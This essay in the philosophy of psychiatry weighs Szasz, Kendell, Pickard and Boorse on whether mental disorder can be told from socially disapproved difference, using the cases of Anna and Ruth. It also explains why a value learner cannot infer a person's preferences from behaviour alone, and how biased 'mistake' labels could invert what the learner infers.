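# Telling genuine mental disorder from socially disapproved difference

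## What is the problem, and why would a value learner care?

A mental disorder is a condition in which something in a person's mind has gone wrong in the medical sense. Socially disapproved difference is conduct that other people object to, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, two women, Anna and Ruth, hardly ever leave home. Anna wants to see her friends, but at the front door her heart races, she feels certain she will collapse, and she turns back. Ruth likes her own company, and her relatives think the way she lives is shameful. Most people would say that Anna has a disorder and Ruth does not, even though their lives look alike from the outside. Since at least the 1960s, philosophers of psychiatry have tried to state the principle behind that judgment.

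### Disorder, deviance and dysfunction

Disorder is a broad term that covers disease, illness and pathology, which some authors separate. Deviance is departure from what a society expects or approves, whatever the cause. Maricopa Community Colleges, in a psychology teaching text, define it as behaviour that violates social norms or cultural expectations, and add that those norms differ between cultures and change over time. Disorder and deviance can occur together or separately. A man in a manic episode may be both ill and a public nuisance, while a girl who is terrified of speaking may have a disorder even though everyone around her mistakes her silence for modesty and approves of it.

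Dysfunction is the failure of a part or mechanism inside a person to perform its natural function, which is what it is biologically for. A heart that does not pump is a clear example. Anna's fear seems similar because it occurs when there is no danger, but nobody can directly inspect the mechanism that produces it, and theories differ on what determines a mechanism's function.

American psychiatry already uses the word "dysfunction" to draw the line. Illinois State University's *DSM conceptualization of Mental Disorder* reproduces the definition from the DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American diagnostic manual. It defines a mental disorder as a clinically significant disturbance in a person's thinking, emotion regulation or behaviour that reflects a dysfunction in the processes underlying mental functioning. Socially deviant behaviour ("political, religious, or sexual") and conflicts between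 the individual and society do not qualify unless they result from a dysfunction in the individual. So the shame of Ruth's relatives does not settle whether there is a disorder. But applying the rule requires an account of dysfunction, which the definition does not give. The definition also exempts any "expectable or culturally approved" response to a common loss, so it still relies partly on a culture's approval, even though it is meant to exclude social disapproval.

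A criterion for mental disorder can count a mere difference as a disorder, or it can miss a real disorder. An American physician made the first error in the 1850s when he ascribed a disease he called drapetomania to enslaved people who ran away. People misclassified in this way may get treatment they never needed, and others stop taking their word for what they want. When a criterion makes the second error, a person who has a real disorder is told she is shy or lazy and gets no help. It is easy to avoid the first error by counting nobody as disordered, or the second by counting every odd or unhappy person, but it is hard to keep both errors rare at once, using evidence that does more than reflect social disapproval.

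### Why behaviour does not reveal values on its own

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour and from what people say about it. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system starts with this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

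Inferring preferences from behaviour can work very well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of route preferences for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. It presumably helps that drivers usually know where they want to go and try to get there.

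Even if people are perfectly rational, many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust give a trivial estimator that sets the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly, but it is generally not the true one. Economists get a unique answer by adding restrictions, such as assuming they already know the reward of one action in every situation. If the restriction is false, the model still fits the data equally well, and the error only becomes visible when circumstances change and the predictions fail. Better experiments can remove some of this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant.

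That proof concerns agents who pursue their rewards competently. Anna, at the front door, does not.

### A policy, a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer when it does not know how rational the person is. Their notation is short. A policy π is a complete rule of behaviour: for each situation, the action that the person takes. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p is whatever turns the reward into the policy, with all the person's foresight, biases and lapses inside it, so that

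p(R) = π.

The learner sees π. It needs R, and it cannot get from π to R without some view of p.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the best case for the learner, in which it already knows the human's policy π completely and further observation cannot help. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. To prove this, they use a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Observed behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

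Suppose that a woman can stay in or go out each evening, and that she always stays in. At least these three accounts fit her policy:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, p: takes the action with the highest reward | R: staying in 1, going out −1 | She likes staying in and does what she likes |
| Anti-rational, −p: takes the action with the lowest reward | −R: staying in −1, going out 1 | She longs to go out and does the opposite |
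| Indifferent: outputs "stay in" whatever the reward | 0 for both | She has no preference and stays in regardless |

The anti-rational row works by double negation. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. This is absurd as an account of a whole life, since nobody manages to defeat all her own wishes, but it is plausible as an account of one part of a life. It comes close to what a clinician might say about Anna at the door.

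The learner also cannot rely on a cautious policy to limit its regret, which is the gap between what a policy achieves and the best it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, for any policy the learner adopts, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Without an assumption about the planner, the learner cannot rule out that this reward function is the person's own.

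### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, compares theories about preferences with a joke theory of physics in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can distinguish the angel theory from general relativity, and the choice between them doesn't matter for prediction because both predict the same things. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree on every action she will ever take, but a machine that maximises the preferences in one account may do the reverse of a machine that maximises those in the other.

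Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their proofs hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short, such as applying a planner to a reward or putting a minus sign before both. In such a language, some useless accounts come within a small constant of the simplest account that fits. These include the indifferent planner with zero reward, and a planner that greedily maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. They are nearly as simple because running the planner on the reward in any account that fits produces the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into one of these accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), since only two minus signs separate them. A preference for short programs therefore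 does little to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

They also argue, without proving it, that the reasonable account, the one that matches human judgement about what is and isn't a bias, is more complex than the useless ones. A reasonable account has to specify how strong every bias is. In the anchoring experiments they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures and between people, and Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that some participants changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. And nobody has found a simple way to infer values from behaviour, despite a very long search.

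This is only suggestive, because human behaviour is complicated too, and the reasonable account might be the shortest way to generate it. In the conference reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer objected that the submitted version assumed the extra complexity without argument, but found the reply convincing and raised the score. The same reviewer thought that the theorem about regret was close to an earlier one by Everitt and colleagues, and that the result about simplicity was the main novelty. Another reviewer complained that the paper contained no human data. The later text labels the disputed claim a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of the minus signs remains, because a learner that favoured the reasonable account for its brevity would find the mirror image at most a few bits longer or shorter,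 depending on the programming language.

The learner lacks a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a value or an error. It cannot get this premise from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the gap to Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is. They also point out that people judge one another irrational all the time, and often agree, although the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. So people must share premises that they did not get from observation. Successful prediction cannot test those premises. According to *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up post, the point of ascribing preferences in this sense is to find out what would satisfy the person, not to predict what she will do.

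How much a value learner can recover about a person's preferences depends heavily on what it assumes about her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that watches someone who is still finding out what she likes. If the predictor assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn to pick actions that serve her well, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of her whole reward function. If it assumes instead that she chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward, and that her estimates converge on the truth, it can estimate all her rewards, with a provable bound on the error, by counting how often she takes each action. Both sets of assumptions have her improving with experience, so neither fits a woman who has turned back at the same door every evening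 for ten years.

### How a label breaks the tie

The easiest premise to obtain is someone else's opinion. A mistake label is a human judgement that a choice was irrational or pathological and so does not show what the chooser values. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between two accounts of the woman who stays in: she is rational and has reward R, or she is anti-rational and has reward −R. Both predict that she stays in, so after a thousand evenings the odds are still even. Then a relative remarks that staying in is her illness and that she would love to go out. If the learner assumes that 90 per cent of real mistakes draw such a remark but only 10 per cent of other choices do, Bayes' rule raises the probability of −R from 0.5 to 0.9, a change that no amount of watching could produce. If the woman is Anna, the learner now favours the correct account.

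If the woman is Ruth, the remark is a false mistake label, because her choice was not a mistake. The learner observes the same behaviour and gets the same remark, so it becomes just as confident that she wants to go out. Since there are only two options, it infers the exact reverse of what she values. Ruth cannot correct it by staying in, because the learner expects a person who defeats her own wishes to do the same. The error is in the 10 per cent figure. If Ruth's relatives would have said the same of any woman who lived as she does, whatever she wanted, the chance of the remark was 90 per cent on either account, and the remark should have left the odds even.

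A reader's comment under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows how far this freedom extends, using two accounts that can both fit everything a man does. If we classify his coffee drinking as a mistake, the machine infers that he does not really want coffee. It can also infer that he wants heroin, if we classify his not taking it as a mistake because he would want it once he had tried it.

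Besides other people's opinions, a value learner could look at the calculations inside a person's head. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold. She calls. She might want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Her calculations would differ, though, so someone who could read them and knew what each part stood for could tell which reward was hers.

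A theory of dysfunction could similarly help with Anna and Ruth, by letting us judge whether the mechanism behind a choice is working without asking who approves of the choice. This would not settle whether the choice is a mistake, since a person with a disorder can still make choices that are not mistakes. But it might give a learner some reason to believe Anna's relatives and doubt Ruth's. Can anyone tell when something has gone wrong in a person without relying, at some step, on other people's disapproval? And would the answer be firm enough for a value learner to decide which labels to throw out?

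## Is there any genuine mental disorder to separate out? Szasz's challenge

Anyone who looks for a line between mental disorder and disapproved difference assumes that some people really have mental disorders. The American psychiatrist Thomas Szasz (1960), in *The Myth of Mental Illness*, denied this. He argued that mental illness exists only in the sense that witches once existed. He accepted that the people psychiatrists treat have real troubles, just as people in the Middle Ages had real troubles that they blamed on witches. He objected to calling these troubles "illness", and to what doctors, courts and families do to people once they have applied that name.

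### The argument of 1960

Szasz did not number his steps, but his main argument goes roughly like this:

1. To be ill is to deviate from some norm.
2. In bodily illness the norm is the structural and functional integrity of the body, which anatomy and physiology can describe.
3. In so-called mental illness the norm is psychosocial, ethical or legal.
4. Only a deviation from the bodily norm is literally an illness.
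5. So mental illness is illness only by metaphor, and what the phrase really names is "problems in living".

Problems in living are the difficulties people have in deciding how to live and in getting on with one another. Szasz granted that calling bodily health desirable is also a value judgment, but he thought physicians could say what a healthy body is without relying on that judgment, while psychiatrists could not say what a healthy mind is without relying on values. If psychiatrists take vengefulness or divorce as a sign of mental illness, they assume that people ought to be kind and stay married. If they hold that only a mentally ill person would commit murder, they use the law as their standard of health.

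Szasz does not explicitly state in his 1960 paper that only a bodily deviation is literally an illness, but his argument depends on this claim. Without it, the other premises would show only that there are two kinds of illness, measured against different norms.

Szasz also asked who applies the norm. Sometimes it is the patient, as when an artist decides that he has a work inhibition and looks for a psychotherapist. Sometimes it is a relative, an employer or a court, and then the psychiatrist may be working for them rather than for the patient. Anna, who wants to go out and cannot, is in the artist's position. If Ruth ever sees a psychiatrist, it will probably be because her relatives sent for one.

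Many psychiatrists in 1960 expected research to find a neurological defect, perhaps a very subtle one, behind every mental illness. Szasz replied that syphilis of the brain is a disease of the brain, and that anyone who thinks all mental illness is like this should say "brain disease" and drop the term "mental illness". He also doubted that the research would succeed. He argued that a defect in the nervous system can explain why a man is blind in part of his visual field, but not why he believes in Communism or believes that he is already dead.

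### Does illness require a lesion?

In *The Concept of Disease and its Implications for Psychiatry*, the British psychiatrist Robert Kendell (1975) identified the absence of lesions, meaning damage or abnormal change in the body's tissues, as the core of Szasz's case. As Kendell presented the case, a long search had found no consistent physical abnormality in people regarded as mentally ill, and their "illness" consisted simply in alarming others or believing what others did not. This argument depends on the assumption that illness requires a lesion.

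Kendell and the American philosopher of psychiatry Jerome Wakefield both replied that ordinary medicine does not require a lesion to call a condition a disease. Pies (1979), in *On Myths and Countermyths*, points to migraine and idiopathic epilepsy (epilepsy without a known cause), which count as diseases although physicians find no obvious lesion. Wakefield adds that some anatomical abnormalities are not disorders, such as a heart that lies on the right side of the chest and pumps well. So a lesion seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for disorder. A pathologist needs some idea of what an organ is supposed to do to tell a harmful abnormality from a harmless one, which is why Wakefield replaces the lesion criterion with the failure of a natural function.

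Szasz could answer that an unknown lesion may exist, and that physicians who call migraine a disease expect someone to find its physical basis. But people called epilepsy a disease long before 1858, when the German pathologist Rudolf Virchow located the basis of all disease in the cell, so they can hardly have meant "a condition with a cellular lesion". If expecting a future discovery justifies calling migraine a disease, Szasz needs to explain why it doesn't justify calling schizophrenia one.

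Szasz has a better answer in his own wording, which mentions the functional integrity of the body as well as its structure. An epileptic seizure is a change in brain function, whether or not anyone finds damage. This lets him count epilepsy as a disease, but it also weakens his case against mental illness. If altered functioning is enough for illness, he has to explain why Anna's panic at the front door does not count, which requires an account of normal functioning that he never gives.

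Kendell criticized the lesion concept of disease for decades. Szasz, in *Fifty Years After The Myth of Mental Illness*, a 2010 preface, quotes him as writing in 1981 that the concept had been "discredited beyond redemption", and complains that he did not say how. In 1991 Kendell argued that schizophrenia has no weaker standing as a disease than tuberculosis or malaria. The microbes exist, he wrote, but the diseases we attribute to them are concepts, as schizophrenia is. Szasz answered that a physician can demonstrate the microbes in a patient's fluids or tissues, while no similar objective evidence supports a diagnosis of depression or schizophrenia.

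Szasz is right that this difference is real, and it makes psychiatric diagnoses much harder to check. But a diagnosis that nobody can check may still be true. Physicians diagnosed tuberculosis for a long time before anyone had seen the bacterium, and many of their patients did have the disease.

There are also accounts of disease that don't require a lesion. Pies argues that there has never been a single set of criteria for disease, and that a view centred on the patient's suffering and incapacity has existed alongside the anatomical one for millennia. He counts schizophrenia as a disease because it involves such suffering and incapacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychiatry* describes a similar split within psychiatry over the medical model. A strong interpretation of the model defines disease as an abnormality in an underlying bodily system, while a minimal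 one defines it as a set of symptoms that unfolds in a regular way. The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin used the minimal notion to distinguish what we now call schizophrenia from other conditions.

These alternatives show that we don't have to accept Szasz's account of illness, but neither of them separates disorder from difference. Bereavement brings suffering and incapacity, and falling in love has a fairly regular course, but neither is a disorder. If suffering were enough for disorder, Ruth's relatives could also give her one by shaming her, because their disapproval could make her suffer.

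### Are the norms of mental illness always social?

Szasz's claim about norms does not depend on lesions. His best example is a man who says he is Napoleon. A psychiatrist will count this as a symptom only if she believes he is not Napoleon. Szasz concludes that calling something a mental symptom involves covertly comparing the patient's ideas with those of the observer and her society.

The observer does make a comparison, but the man's belief is false because he is not Napoleon, and it would still be false if everyone around him approved of it. Szasz's next step is more convincing. Many people hold false beliefs without being ill, so the psychiatrist also has to decide which false beliefs are symptoms. She might easily excuse the errors her own society shares and treat the ones it finds strange as symptoms.

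A social norm can bring someone to a doctor without being part of what is wrong. A teacher may notice that a boy is falling behind his school's standard, and the cause may turn out to be poor eyesight. The standard helped to reveal the problem, but poor eyesight is not a deviation from a school's standard. Szasz's own examples are similar. He writes that people with syphilis of the brain show peculiarities of thinking and behaviour, and presumably their families noticed the behaviour first. Those symptoms are also hard to reconcile with his claim that a disease of the brain appears as blindness or paralysis and not as complicated behaviour. He could reply that the infection does not explain why a patient thinks he is Napoleon and not Caesar. That may be so, but a fever doesn't explain what a delirious woman sees on the ceiling either, and her delirium is still part of her illness.

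Anna has an intense alarm reaction when there is no danger, and we can say what looks wrong with this without mentioning anyone's approval. Whether it is a failure depends on what fear is for. Szasz anticipated and rejected an answer based on natural function. The pancreas may have a natural function, he wrote, but asking for the natural function of a person is like asking for the meaning of life. People of different religions have kidneys so alike that a surgeon can transplant one between them, but their beliefs and habits may make it impossible for them to live together. This is a good argument against doctors who claim to know how a person should live. It doesn't refute the claim that Anna's reaction is a failure, because that claim depends on the function of fear, not of a whole person.

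Szasz also contrasts bodily diseases, which have causes, with the conduct of so-called mental patients, who have reasons for what they do. But a person's conduct can have both. Anna turns back because she thinks she is about to collapse. That belief gives her a good reason to turn back, and something causes her to have it every evening.

Szasz's claim about norms fits some diagnoses much better than others. It is convincing for vengefulness and divorce, where it is hard to say what is wrong without appealing to a moral ideal. He extends it to every diagnosis, but his examples do not support that.

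Much of the appeal of Szasz's view comes from the history of psychiatry rather than from the argument about norms. In *The myth of mental illness: 50 years later*, an address to British psychiatrists, Szasz (2010) compares mental hospitals to prisons and describes an ever-expanding list of disorders, with politicians and judges deciding what belongs on it. Wakefield replies that the misuse of a concept does not show that the concept is empty. People can misuse an HIV diagnosis too, but the virus still exists. This reply works against anyone who argues from abuse alone, but it is weaker against the argument about norms. A critic who accepts that argument can say that there is a test for HIV, but that once the abuses of psychiatry are removed, there is nothing left for a test to find.

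### Szasz's restatement: a truth by definition

The 2010 address states the thesis in its purest form, and Szasz no longer presents it as something that research could confirm or refute. He adopts what he calls the pathologist's definition of illness, "the structural or functional alteration of cells, tissues and organs", and infers that mental illness is a metaphor. He says that if we accept the definition, this is an analytic truth, which means it is true because of the meanings of the words, like "bachelors are unmarried".

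This lets Szasz answer a common objection. People often tell him about someone whose "mental illness" turned out to be a brain tumour, and predict that all mental illnesses will one day turn out to be bodily diseases. Szasz replies that the person with the tumour never had a mental illness, because the physician had misdiagnosed a bodily one. When doctors identified some forms of madness as effects of beriberi or neurosyphilis, responsibility for those conditions passed from psychiatry to neurology. If all other mental illnesses also turned out to be bodily diseases, the term "mental illness" would refer to nothing.

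The answer is consistent, but it leaves the thesis with very little content. Suppose a laboratory tomorrow finds the same brain alteration in everyone who has Anna's fear. Szasz would have to say that Anna was ill all along. The doctor who said so ten years ago would have been right that something had gone wrong in her, and wrong only about which department should treat it. The definition does not rule out that many of today's psychiatric diagnoses are correct in the same way.

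Szasz also needs a reason why everyone should adopt the pathologist's definition of disease. He argues that it is useful and stable, whereas politicians and psychiatrists add gambling or smoking to the list of diseases. This is a sensible reason for caution about new diagnoses, but it shows that the definition has practical advantages, not that conditions outside it are imaginary. Pies thinks that Szasz has simplified even Virchow's view.

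A smaller dispute concerns the word "metaphor". In a later essay in Psychiatric Times, Pies points out that metaphors are intentional comparisons, and that reporters did not seem to be speaking figuratively when they wrote about the "severe mental illness" of James Holmes, the man accused of a mass shooting in Colorado in 2012. Pies is probably right about the reporters, but this does little to weaken Szasz's argument. Szasz can reply that people who talk of mental illness mean it literally and are mistaken, as were people who accused their neighbours of witchcraft.

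### Pickard's defence

In *Mental illness is indeed a myth*, the philosopher Hanna Pickard (2009) tries to defend Szasz without first settling what "illness" means. Pickard uses a type of thought experiment that philosophers apply to words for natural kinds, such as "water" or "gold". They imagine something that has the surface features of a kind but not its underlying nature, or the reverse, and ask which of the two determines whether the word applies. For example, a liquid could look and taste like water but have a different chemical composition. Many philosophers conclude that it would not be water.

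Mavinkurve's *The Moral Character of Mental Illness* summarises Pickard's argument about schizophrenia. Suppose scientists discover a brain change that accompanies schizophrenia so reliably that doctors start to diagnose the condition by it. They then find a woman who has the change but none of the symptoms. She does not hear voices, she is not distressed, and nobody finds her behaviour odd. We would probably say that she has latent schizophrenia, but we would not say that she is mentally ill. Pickard concludes that we apply the term "mental illness" on the basis of superficial symptoms, such as distress and departures from psychosocial and ethical norms, rather than the underlying condition that a scientist would study. So even if brain research succeeded completely, it would not show that "mental illness" names a scientific category.

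This argument improves on Szasz's in two ways. It already assumes that there is a lesion, so discovering one would not refute it, and it does not require psychiatrists to stop treating people. Pickard doubts that schizophrenia or the personality disorders will prove to be scientifically valid categories, but she thinks science can explain their symptoms. She argues that some personality disorders involve failures of character, and that mental health services can still appropriately treat people who have them.

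Mavinkurve objects that distress is just as typical of bodily illness. Kendell had argued that neither minds nor bodies fall ill, only people, and that pain and suffering belong to both kinds of illness. If people are called ill because they suffer in both cases, Pickard has found no difference between the two. Tuberculosis supports the objection. A woman can carry the bacterium for years without symptoms, and doctors would say she has a latent infection, but few people would call her ill. Pickard describes the same pattern for schizophrenia, yet nobody infers from it that tuberculosis is a myth. Kendell did conclude, more broadly, that physical illness is as mythical as mental illness, and the sociologist Peter Sedgwick similarly held that every judgement of illness is a value judgement.

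Mavinkurve tries to rescue Szasz's view by changing what "mental illness" refers to. He proposes that it refers to some of the many ways in which people live contrary to their own flourishing, which he calls moral deviations. He imagines Robert, who is chronically lazy, and Evan, who has a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder and avoids things because he dreads failure and change. Both are living badly by this standard, and both have a history that explains why. Mavinkurve infers that psychiatrists have no good reason to look for a dysfunction in Evan but not in Robert. If we knew everything that had happened to Evan, his anxiety would seem a proportionate result. Mavinkurve keeps bodily illness separate for the reason Szasz gave in 1960, that bodily health can be defined in anatomical and physiological terms.

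Being able to explain fully how a person's condition arose is weak evidence that nothing is dysfunctional. If we knew exactly how a skier fell, his broken leg would not surprise us, but it would still be broken. Similarly, explaining how Evan became anxious does not settle whether his anxiety is now working as it should. Mavinkurve himself makes an exception for depression caused by a neurochemical problem, so he needs a way to recognise such depression, and a person's life history cannot provide it.

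Pickard's argument is the better of the two, but it gives us reason to doubt only that "mental illness" is a scientific term, not that something has gone wrong in the people we apply it to. The woman in her own example has something wrong with her brain.

### What Szasz's view would mean for sorting diagnoses

If Szasz is right, every diagnosis of mental disorder is false because it gives a medical name to a problem in living. The physician who ascribed drapetomania to runaway slaves was treating disobedience as a disease. On Szasz's view, a doctor who diagnoses Anna with a disorder makes the same kind of mistake. There would then be no sound diagnoses to separate from the ones that only record disapproval.

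Szasz can still draw two distinctions. The first is between brain disease and everything else. Szasz notes that neurosyphilis and homosexuality both left psychiatry's list of mental illnesses, neurosyphilis because doctors identified it as a brain disease and homosexuality because they decided it was not a disease at all. The distinction classifies both correctly. But it relies on a known bodily abnormality, so it cannot separate Anna from Ruth unless someone finds one in Anna.

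The other distinction is between people who ask for help and people who have it forced on them. Szasz restricted his own practice to conversations with consenting adults. He would gladly have talked to Anna but would have refused to visit Ruth at her relatives' request. This distinction protects Ruth without any theory of disorder, but we can't use it to judge whether a diagnosis is correct. The girl who is too frightened to speak never asks for help, and the man in a manic episode may turn it down because he has never felt better. On Szasz's view, anyone who says these two have a disorder is as mistaken as the physician who said the same of the slaves.

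## Can biology and statistics settle it without value judgments? Boorse's theory

Szasz thought that physicians could say what a healthy body is without relying on values, but he never explained how. The American philosopher Christopher Boorse tried to do so in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977). He argued that health is normal functioning, and that we can use biology to identify the functions and statistics to determine what is normal. If this biostatistical theory is right, whether Anna or Ruth has a disorder is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

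Boorse's 1977 paper deals with physical health and leaves out psychological examples because he thought them too controversial, though he shared Szasz's assumption that a legitimate notion of mental health must closely parallel the physical one. The theory therefore has to work for livers and bones before anyone can apply it to fear or sociability with confidence, and much of the dispute about it has concerned physical examples.

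### The definition

Boorse's definition has four clauses:

1. The reference class, the group with which we compare a person, is a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design. Boorse takes this to be an age group of one sex of a species, such as girls aged seven to nine.
2. A normal function of a part or process is the contribution it typically makes, in members of that class, to their individual survival and reproduction.
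3. Health is a matter of readiness: each part inside the organism can do all of its normal jobs when the usual occasions for them arise, at least as efficiently as is typical of the class.
4. A disease is a kind of condition inside the organism that makes one or more of these abilities less efficient than is typical.

Boorse uses "disease" for every kind of disorder, including birth defects, broken bones and gunshot wounds. He writes "readiness" because many parts of the body and mind work only when needed. A haemophiliac whose family protects him from every cut still has a disease, since his blood would not clot if he bled. Similarly, Anna would still have her trouble on a day when she had no reason to leave the house. Boorse includes "at least" so that unusually good functioning, such as a long-distance runner's very efficient heart, does not count as disease.

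The definition implies that an impairment shared by nearly everyone in a class is not a disease, because it is typical. But physicians count tooth decay as a disease although almost everybody has it. Boorse could explain tooth decay, because it attacks particular spots and most people's teeth are sound at any given spot. Lung irritation from polluted air is harder to explain, since it spreads evenly. He therefore added that when something in the environment limits a functional ability, the result is a disease even if everybody has it. Under this addition, if a war left a whole population unable to sleep, all of them would presumably have a disorder.

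The added clause does not cover universal diseases with purely internal causes. If every old man's arteries thickened for such reasons, Boorse would have to call this normal ageing, and he admitted that some medical texts disagree. Others have tried to repair the theory. Kraemer, in *Statistical theories of functions and the problem of epidemic disease* (2013), offers a new statistical account of function meant to handle epidemic and universal diseases.

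### What the parts are for

Boorse needs an account of function that does not depend on ideas about how people ought to live, so he defines function in terms of goals. A system has a goal, in his sense, if it adjusts its behaviour to changes in its surroundings in ways that keep leading to the same result. Living things contain a hierarchy of such systems. Cells make certain compounds, the compounds help muscles to contract, the muscles let a spider spin its web, and the web helps the spider to survive and reproduce. The function of a part is its contribution to the goals at the top of the hierarchy, so the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise. The contribution also has to be typical. If a squirrel catches its tail in a crack and so fails to reach a road where a car would have killed it, defence against cars does not become a function of squirrels' tails.

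Boorse can therefore answer Szasz, who said that asking for a person's natural function is like asking for the meaning of life. Boorse asks only what a person's parts contribute to survival and reproduction, and he does not claim that anyone ought to care about either.

Boorse concedes that biology offers several candidates for the top goal in the hierarchy. An animal's behaviour may also help its species or its genes to survive, and which goal counts depends partly on the biologist's interests. He chose individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks seem to do so. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, defends the theory but puts passing on genes at the top, with survival and reproduction as lesser goals that usually serve it. A prairie dog that gives a warning call endangers itself, but nothing is wrong with it, because the call helps relatives that share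 many of its genes. Survival and reproduction can also conflict. A female octopus starves while she tends her eggs, and a surgeon could lengthen her life by removing her optic nerves. Hausman says that Boorse's theory leaves unclear whether such a change is pathological, and he suggests judging functioning separately for each goal. This could matter for Ruth, because her love of solitude may make her less likely to have children without making her less likely to reach old age.

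### Disease and what deserves treatment

Boorse distinguishes theoretical health, the absence of disease, from practical health, which is roughly the absence of any illness that needs treatment. He argues that a judgment about disease neither implies nor follows from a judgment about treatment. Doctors prescribe contraceptives without thinking that fertility is a disease, and they recognise many diseases that they cannot treat. A disease can even be welcome, since cowpox could save a person's life during a smallpox epidemic and short sight could keep a man out of the infantry. Being short or needing sleep can be a nuisance without being a disease. Boorse keeps the word "illness" for diseases that incapacitate someone to some extent, and he allows that calling a person ill supports value judgments about treatment and responsibility.

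This distinction lets Boorse accept verdicts that might otherwise sound like condemnations. He held, for example, that homosexuality is a disease, but said this did not make it bad or in need of treatment. The distinction also explains why, unlike Wakefield, he does not require a disease to harm anyone.

But the distinction gives Ruth little protection. If the desire for company typically helps people survive and have children, and Ruth has far less of it than most women her age, then under Boorse's theory she has a disease, as Anna presumably does. Boorse would add that this gives nobody a reason to treat Ruth or overrule her, but her relatives are unlikely to see it that way. So Ruth and Anna could still get the same label, even if disapproval plays no part in the theory.

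### A score of 28

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first clause. Suppose psychologists can measure how well a person's fear distinguishes danger from safety. Among women of Anna's age, the mean score is 50 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 10. The definition sets no cut-off for a less than typical score. Kraemer sets the normal range at two standard deviations on either side of the mean, which would put the cut-off here at 50 − (2 × 10) = 30. Anna scores 28, which is 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 1.4 per cent of women her age score that low. Because her score is below the cut-off, she has a disease according to the theory.

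Suppose we treat women who have been afraid to leave home for at least a year as their own reference class. Their mean score is 28, with a standard deviation of 5.

| Reference class | Mean | Standard deviation | Cut-off | Anna's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women of her age | 50 | 10 | 30 | 28 | Disease |
| Women long afraid to leave home | 28 | 5 | 18 | 28 | Healthy |

Anna is the same in both rows, and the arithmetic is correct in both. Most people will think the second class is absurd, but it is hard to say why without assuming that these women have a disorder, and the theory is supposed to be used to decide whether they do.

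### Why age and sex?

Kingma's *What is it to be healthy?* (2007) makes this objection using heavy drinkers. If we compare a heavy drinker's liver only with the livers of other heavy drinkers, it may well be normal. Boorse cannot avoid the problem by comparing everyone with the whole species, because a level of testosterone that is healthy in a man is a sign of disease in a woman. The theory therefore needs some reference classes and has to exclude others. If we choose them because we already know that blindness is a disease and being a woman is not, the theory is circular, so Boorse needs an independent fact that favours age and sex as reference classes.

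Boorse's phrase for a reference class is "a natural class of uniform functional design", and Kingma argues that none of three possible meanings of "natural" picks out the right classes. If it means occurring in nature, it applies equally to people with pneumonia. If it means common, it wrongly includes short-sighted people and excludes queen bees, which are rare but surely have a design of their own. *Defining mental disorder* (2011), an essay on natural function in psychiatry, says that reference classes cannot go below a certain size, but a minimum size would still not exclude the short-sighted. "Natural" could also mean that the class is a real division in nature, which scientists discover rather than invent. But people with Down's syndrome seem to form such a class as much as men do, because in both groups a genetic structure produces recognisable features.

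Uniformity does not help, because people who have the same genetic syndrome often resemble one another closely, which is how doctors recognise it. "Design" is not much clearer. It includes Huntington's disease if it means whatever our genes encode, and sickle-cell anaemia if it means whatever natural selection maintains. Kingma does not examine this last option in detail, partly because Boorse rejects the idea that function depends on evolutionary history. Her argument therefore does not rule out a theory like Wakefield's, which accepts that idea.

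Kingma anticipates a reply from Boorse. Medicine might have studied some other distinction, he can say, but the distinction between health and disease just is the one that uses age and sex. A builder who chooses wood over concrete makes a value judgment, but that does not make "wood" an evaluative concept. Kingma accepts this reply but argues that it deprives his theory of its main attraction. She imagines a rival theory that is identical to his except for one additional reference class (her example is sexual orientation). Suppose that the rival theory compares solitary people only with one another. Ruth might then count as diseased on Boorse's theory but healthy on the rival. To find out which is right, we would have to know whether solitary people are a proper reference class, and we cannot learn that from any fact about Ruth. Kingma grants that once we have fixed the classes, we can apply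 the theory to a case without making any social judgment, but she argues that our choice of classes may already reflect our views about how people should be.

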